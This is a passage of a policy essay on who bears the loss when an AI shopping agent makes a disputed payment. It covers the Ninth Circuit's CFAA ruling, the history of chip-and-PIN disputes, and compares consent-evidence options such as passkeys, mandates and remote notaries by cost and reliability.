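The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that in Power Ventures, the company's own systems had sent messages directly. A provider whose agent logs in from the provider's servers might therefore lose a similar case. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's acts under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

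Amazon has since turned to those terms. It asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). That weekend it had also begun blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate conditions its customers have agreed to. Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.

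If the agent counts as Ana's tool, then she is the one visiting the store and may be breaking its rules. The store might close her account or cancel the order. That wouldn't make the payment unauthorized in her dispute with the bank, because authorization depends on her permission, not the store's.

### "Your key signed it"

Better records could make disputes fairer or give banks a new reason to reject every claim. British banks have already had a version of this argument.

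In the mid-2000s, British banks replaced signed card receipts with chip cards and PINs. When customers denied making a transaction, banks often replied that the chip and PIN had worked, so the customer must have made the payment or been careless with the PIN. In *Job v. Halifax* (2009), Alain Job denied making about £2,100 of cash withdrawals. His bank had destroyed the card and no longer had some of the cryptographic records that an expert could have used to check the bank's version of events. The judge accepted the remaining logs as proof that somebody had used Job's real card and PIN, and Job lost the case.

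The next year, Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues at Cambridge published *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010). They placed a small device between a stolen card and a shop's terminal. It signaled to the terminal that the card had accepted the PIN, while the card treated the purchase as one authorized by signature. Any four digits worked, and the receipt recorded a verified PIN. The attack didn't work at cash machines, so it can't explain Job's withdrawals, but it showed that the record a bank relied on could be wrong about the fact in dispute. A passkey's "user verified" flag is the same kind of record, and a bank should be just as ready to have it tested.

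*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) describes an earlier effect of letting banks blame customers. American banks generally had to refund a disputed cash withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their system was secure. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore suggest that staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

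The case for better evidence is still strong. If Ana signed a $5,000 limit and the agent paid $48,000, she can prove the excess without asking anyone to trust her memory. An honest roofer can show that she had authorized the agent he dealt with. Without such records, banks and merchants have to guess who is lying, and they may refuse to deal with agents to protect themselves.

A bank might wrongly treat proof of the signature as proof of everything else. This already happens to people who approve payments to fraudsters. A signature would prove only that they approved the payment, which they already admit. Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record* for the Consumer Federation of America, points out that many of these payments count as authorized, so victims get relief only if the provider chooses to give it.

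If the signature is valid in a dispute, it seems reasonable to ask Ana for an explanation, such as that her son had the phone or that the screen showed a different amount. It would be unreasonable to make her prove how the software failed, because the bank, the wallet maker and the agent's provider hold the records. If one of them can't produce the screen she saw, the doubt should count against that company. The EU's rule comes close to this. American law starts with a similar rule, but its exception for access that the customer handed over could remove most of the benefit for people who use agents.

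### Ana's $4,800

The table applies American rules for consumer bank accounts to different versions of Ana's story. In each version, she gave her agent access to the account and reported the problem promptly.

| What happened | Must her bank refund her? | Who else might owe her money |
|---|---|---|
| She set the limit and the agent kept to it | No | The roofer, if he breaks the contract |
| The agent paid $5,200 | Probably not, unless she had told the bank to stop the agent | The agent's provider, depending on its terms |
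| Her son used her phone without permission | Yes, apart from any share of the loss the rules leave with her | Her son |
| Her son used a PIN that she had given him | Probably not | Her son |
| Hidden text made the agent pay a thief | Unsettled | The thief, and perhaps the agent's provider |
| She approved the payment because the roofer lied | Probably not | The roofer |

In the original dispute, the bank must prove authorization. It may only need to show that Ana connected the agent to her account and hadn't told the bank to stop it, not that she saw the roofer's name or knew that the deposit was non-refundable. Her strongest answer would be that someone else set up the agent. The bank would then need evidence of who did, and she could challenge its record of a valid login.

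What she saw and understood would matter more in a claim against the agent's provider. If the provider's approval screen had left out the non-refundable term, she might argue that the provider misled her or did its job carelessly. But she would normally have to prove that claim using records the provider holds, and the provider's terms might limit what she could recover.

In a dispute with the roofer, she might argue that she never agreed to a contract. That argument would be hard to make if she had told him to deal with her agent, and harder still if she had let him start work after learning of the payment. If he had threatened her into approving the payment, a court could set the contract aside and order him to return the $4,800, even though the bank was right to treat the payment as authorized.

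## Comparing the options for auditable consent

Banks, merchants and the companies that provide agents have to decide what evidence to collect long before anyone like Ana complains. Collecting better evidence takes more time and money, and usually means that somebody learns more about Ana.

The table compares six options. The company that provides the agent signs a "provider's mandate", and Ana signs a "verified mandate" with her own identity-checked key.

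| | Platform's own log | OAuth grant | Passkey approval of one act | Provider's mandate | Verified mandate | Remote notary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which person was it? | Whoever used the account | Whoever was logged in | Whoever could unlock the key | Whoever used the account | The person the issuer checked, or someone with her phone and PIN | The person in the recording |
| Did she take part at the time? | Unclear | Someone did, on the day of the grant | Someone did, for this act | Someone did, when setting the limits | Someone did, when setting the limits | Yes, at the signing |
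| What did she see? | Unknown, unless the platform saved the screen | Often one word, such as "payments" | The payee and amount, on a trusted display | The limits, on a trusted display | The limits, on a trusted display | The document, if the recording shows it |
| Did she understand and agree willingly? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The notary may notice confusion or fear |
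| Did the act stay within her approval? | Only the platform can check | Yes, but the scope may be very broad | Yes, if the bank paid exactly what she signed | Anyone with the records can check the written limits | Anyone with the records can check the written limits | Yes, if she signed the final document |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | About $1.50 to $4 for the identity check | $25 or more each time |
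| Delay | None | Under a minute, once | About 10 seconds, plus reading | A minute or two per mandate | A few minutes once, then a minute or two per mandate | 10 to 15 minutes each time |
| Privacy | The platform sees everything | The bank learns which agent she uses | The bank learns little it didn't know | The merchant needn't see her spending limit | The issuer also holds her identity details | The service also keeps a video of her |
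| Whom must an outsider trust? | The platform | The bank's server | The bank's enrollment records and the screen | The provider | The issuer and the wallet app | The notary and the video service |

The delays for OAuth and mandates are rough estimates. The options combine well. For example, Ana could sign a mandate for routine spending and use her passkey to approve anything above a set amount.

Two further measures work with all six options. A waiting period delays the payment by, say, 24 hours, during which Ana can cancel it. A second approver is another person who must also agree. The options in the table are weakest at showing whether Ana understood and agreed willingly. Both measures help with this because a fraudster has to keep up the deception for longer or deceive two people.

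A waiting period only works if the bank tells Ana about the pending payment in a message that her agent can't read or delete. A second approver adds little protection if they read only the agent's summary, and they will learn about her finances. Another problem at home is that the obvious person to ask may be the son who has been using her tablet.

### Prices and times

A remote notarization of one document usually costs $25 in the United States. Proof charges $25 for the first notary seal, $15 for each additional seal and $10 for each witness or extra signer. NotaryCam's *Pricing* lists ordinary documents from $25, a single deed at $35 and a full real estate closing from $199. A closing costs $50 more if the customer needs it within 24 hours, and another $50 if a signer has no Social Security number.

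State law helps explain why the prices are so similar. Most states that cap the fee for remote notarization set the cap at $25, according to the National Notary Association's *notary fees by state*, last updated in January 2024. The cap for an in-person acknowledgment is often $5 or $10, and only $2 in New York, but the signer has to get to the notary. OneNotary, which also offers remote notarization, charges from $80 to send a notary to the customer. A remote session can cost more than the legal cap, because a limit like the one in the Florida Senate's *Fees for online notarization* (2025) covers only the notarial act and not the video platform's services.

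Secured Signing's *Notary Pricing Plans* lists $3 for an identity check, $1 for the knowledge quiz and $5 for the first electronic seal. If other companies have similar costs, most of the $25 price pays for the notary and the company's overhead, so cheaper software won't make a human witness much cheaper.

Sessions are short. NotaryLive says the whole process takes 10 to 15 minutes. Notarize's website gives an average of under 15 minutes in one place and 6 minutes in another. These are sales claims and may leave out the time a customer spends looking for her license or retaking the quiz.

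Checking an identity without a notary is much cheaper. Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists a price of $1.50 for examining an identity document and comparing it with a selfie. Proof's *Streamline Notarization and Signing for Your Business* lists identity checks from $4 per person. One check can support years of mandates, whereas a notary charges for each document.

A passkey approval is free for Ana and takes little time. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) reports that signing in takes an average of 8.5 seconds with a passkey, compared with 31.2 seconds with older multi-factor methods. People in Yan's simulated day spent only 142 seconds on 18 approval prompts, or about 8 seconds each, although approving a payment should take longer than signing in because there is something to read.

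### What people say they would delegate

*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorize payments. The 56% matches PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), a survey of 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates that a Visa company commissioned. The 37% does not clearly match the index, in which 35% would give an agent access to their saved payment details and 37% would want to approve every purchase before they felt comfortable with an autonomous agent. PYMNTS may have used another survey or confused these two figures.

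Other surveys found a similar reluctance:

- In a survey by the company SEON, 68% of American adults used an AI agent at least weekly, but 50% were uncomfortable with one using their card even for a purchase they had requested. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reports that this share ranged from 34% of Millennials to 65% of Boomers.
- 60% of Americans would not let AI spend any amount without their approval, according to a Visa announcement on Business Wire.
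- About three-quarters of the American, British and Canadian adults in Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* were uncomfortable with an agent that pays by itself, even if they could set limits in advance. The few who accepted it mostly had routine or cheap purchases in mind.

Survey answers depend on the question. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* that in another Visa survey, 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% would trust Visa to manage payments by agents. Visa has an interest in that result, but such a large difference suggests that people were considering both the software and who would fix any problems.

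People may also act differently once the prompts start arriving, because approving every purchase takes more effort than saying in a survey that you want to. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. They are mostly programmers approving commands, so shoppers may be more careful with their own money. A bank can reasonably use the surveys to decide which controls to offer, but the surveys don't show that customers will use those controls carefully.

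In the PYMNTS index, 45% of people would let an agent place orders under rules they had set, 36% would cap its spending, and 31% of Americans would not trust an autonomous agent under any of the conditions offered. Preferences differ so much that a bank that forced one method on everyone would annoy many of its customers.

### Approve each act, set limits or use a witness?

Approving each action gives the best evidence about a particular payment. Ana sees the final price and the actual payee, and the bank has a signature on both. Yan found that people also block more unrequested actions this way than under general rules.

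The best objection is that people stop paying attention to prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that when volunteers were screened for a small experiment, 13 of the 16 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Even a careful person can miss the combined effect of several approvals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable alone and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, Ana might tell her agent never to hire a roofer without a written contract. On Monday she approves a start date, on Tuesday a message with the code for her gate, and on Thursday the deposit. None of the prompts mentions a contract, but by Thursday she has hired him without one. The paper recommends that an approval screen repeat the user's original request and show the combined effect. That would help Ana, as long as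 something other than the agent works out the combined effect.

Ordinary software can enforce limits set in advance without Ana's attention at the moment of payment. The limits also cap her losses. If her agent may spend $60 an order and place four orders a month, bad orders can cost her at most $240 a month.

However, nobody can write down every condition that matters, and most people who set rules in Yan's experiment postponed the decision by choosing "ask". Their rules had no dollar amounts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a $60 limit would work. "No more than $60 at this store" is still a much safer rule than "nothing extravagant", because software has to interpret vague limits and can make mistakes. Yan also tested an AI classifier that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In simulated bans on one category at a time, it missed 14% of the tools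 that belonged to the banned category.

A human witness, such as a notary, can notice pressure or confusion that software cannot record, and can later describe it to a court. A notary also has no stake in the payment, unlike the bank or the agent's provider.

Notaries are expensive for routine purchases, since a $25 fee on each of fifty grocery orders would come to $1,250. A stronger objection is that nobody knows how often notaries notice that a signer is frightened or deceived, so a bank that pays for one can't say how likely the notary is to notice.

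### Three purchases

The right choice depends on how much money is at stake and how easily Ana could get it back. *Let the Agent Do It* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

**For a $40 grocery order**, a provider's mandate is enough. It could allow one order a week of up to $60 from one store, and expire after a month. It costs no more than the platform's own log and lets others check the limits, whereas the log belongs to a company that might owe Ana money. The log would be enough for a single bad order, which the store or the provider can refund, but weekly orders of $40 come to more than $2,000 a year.

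The agent could still buy the wrong food within the limits, and the mandate wouldn't show whether Ana or her son had set it up. Both problems seem tolerable for groceries.

Ana should approve the exact $4,800 deposit with her passkey once the roofer's invoice arrives. The bank should write the approval screen itself and state the account holder, the amount and that the deposit is non-refundable. It checked her identity when she opened her account, so it doesn't need to check again unless someone linked the passkey recently. If Ana will be out of reach until after Friday, the next best choice is a verified mandate that names the roofer and the $5,000 limit.

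This fails if the roofer is lying about the job, since Ana will approve the payment anyway. It also fails if her son knows her PIN. A one-day wait before the first payment to any new payee would help protect her from a dishonest roofer, but she would have to start by Thursday to meet her deadline.

For **a $100,000 land sale**, Ana should acknowledge the final deed herself in a recorded session with a notary, even if her agent does everything else. A land sale usually needs a notary anyway, so this adds little beyond the recording. Before paying, the buyer's title company should also contact the owner using contact details it found independently. Land sales already take weeks, so waiting a few days between the signature and the transfer would hardly delay anyone. If Ana is ill or elderly, a lawyer would make a good second approver.

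A skilled impostor might still fool the notary. A relative who has persuaded the real Ana that the land is worth half its value might also succeed, because an American notary doesn't advise her on the price.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth adding if

chance of a bad payment × amount lost × share of bad payments the check stops > fee + value of the time it takes

The next table applies this to the three purchases. We invented the risks and assumed that Ana's time is worth $30 an hour, that an approval prompt stops 60% of bad payments, and that a notary stops a quarter of the rest. The 60% is close to the share of unrequested actions that people blocked one by one in Yan's experiment.

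| | Groceries | Deposit | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $40 | $4,800 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a bad payment | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected loss with no check | $0.08 | $48 | $1,000 |
| Loss that approval prevents | $0.05 | $28.80 | $600 |
| Cost of approval | $0.07 (8 seconds) | $0.50 (1 minute) | $10 (20 minutes) |
| Expected loss that remains | $0.03 | $19.20 | $400 |
| Further loss that a notary prevents | $0.01 | $4.80 | $100 |
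| Cost of a notary | $32.50 | $32.50 | $42.50 |

On these numbers, asking Ana to approve each grocery order costs slightly more than it saves. Approval is clearly worthwhile for the deposit, but a notary isn't. Both are worthwhile for the land.

The result for the notary depends heavily on the invented figure that a notary stops a quarter of the remaining bad sales. If the notary stopped only a tenth, the benefit would be $40, just under the $42.50 cost. The calculation also treats every bad payment as a total loss, though Ana might get a refund. It leaves out the recording's value as evidence, which could be far more than $42.50 if it helped her recover the land in court.

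### What changes when people stop reading?

Anthropic's paid testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. If Ana were that inattentive, asking her to approve the deposit would reduce the expected $48 loss by $2.40 instead of $28.80. The prompt would still be worth the 50 cents, but the bank couldn't call it adequate, because $45.60 of the expected loss would remain.

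Other checks become more valuable when Ana stops reading the prompts. Suppose her sister would stop one in ten of the bad payments that Ana lets through, and that her sister's review takes five minutes and costs $2.50. The review prevents $1.92 of expected losses while Ana reads the prompts, which is less than it costs, and $4.56 once she stops, which is more. For the land sale, the notary's benefit rises from $100 to $237.50.

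Prompts for small purchases can also make the important ones less effective. Fifty grocery prompts would prevent about $2.40 of losses. But if they made Ana less attentive and lowered her chance of stopping a bad deposit from 60% to 50%, that would cost her $4.80. The testers saw their prompts in one sitting, so prompts spread over a year would probably do less harm. Even so, the risk is a good reason not to ask Ana about groceries.

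### The minimum evidence file

Whichever option the bank chooses, it should keep nine items for any payment that matters. The table fills them in for the deposit.

| Item | What to keep for the $4,800 | What it helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact terms displayed | The full screen, including the payee, the amount and the non-refundable term | What Ana saw |
| The display's provenance | The app and version, who wrote the text, and whether it came from the signed data | Whether the agent could have changed the screen |
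| Proofing level | How and when the issuer checked her identity, and when it linked the key | Whether an impostor enrolled |
| Signature | The signature, the signed data and the public key | Whether her key approved this text |
| Agent identity | The agent's key, its provider and the model version | Whether Ana or the agent sent the payment |
| Limits | No more than $5,000, to the named roofer, by Friday | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
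| Time | When she approved, when the agent asked for payment and when the money left | The order of events |
| Revocation status | The last check for a cancellation, its time and its result | Whether the permission was still in force |
| Outcome | The receipt, any refund, and any earlier versions she refused | What happened, and how willing she was |

For groceries, software can fill in the file automatically and store the screen once per mandate. For the land sale, the file should also include the deed and the notary's recording.

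The PYMNTS index recommends that merchants keep audit trails for "intent, consent, credentials, and approvals". That list should also include the screen the person saw when giving consent, which is probably the hardest item to recreate later because the provider may have redesigned its app several times before anyone complains.

There is no agreement about who should be responsible for such records. When the same survey asked merchants who should be liable for consent and data governance, 30% chose the merchant, 23% chose the AI provider, and the rest were split among processors, card issuers and networks. Consumers were also split about who should resolve a fraudulent or incorrect purchase by an agent, with 37% choosing the AI agent, 25% the retailer and 20% the bank or card issuer.

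The bank seems the best holder of the full file for the deposit. It may have to prove that Ana authorized the payment, regulators already supervise its records, and it will probably outlast a start-up that makes agents. But the bank is a party to the dispute, so Ana should automatically receive a signed copy when the payment goes through. An outside time-stamp on a hash of the file would stop either of them from changing it later without detection. The provider should keep its own record of her conversation with the agent, but nobody should have to rely on that record alone.

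Card payments involve more companies, and PYMNTS notes that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized. EMVCo's proposed Intent Services would let them look it up. Such a service would protect privacy better by pointing to the file and confirming its hash than by giving every company a copy.

Ana should be able to see the whole file at any time for free. The roofer needs the terms he agreed to and proof that the approval is valid, but not her spending limit, her identity documents or her messages to the agent. The bank's fraud staff should open the rest only when someone disputes the payment, and a court should be able to order all of it. Nobody should use the file for marketing. The bank should log every time someone opens the file and let Ana read the log.
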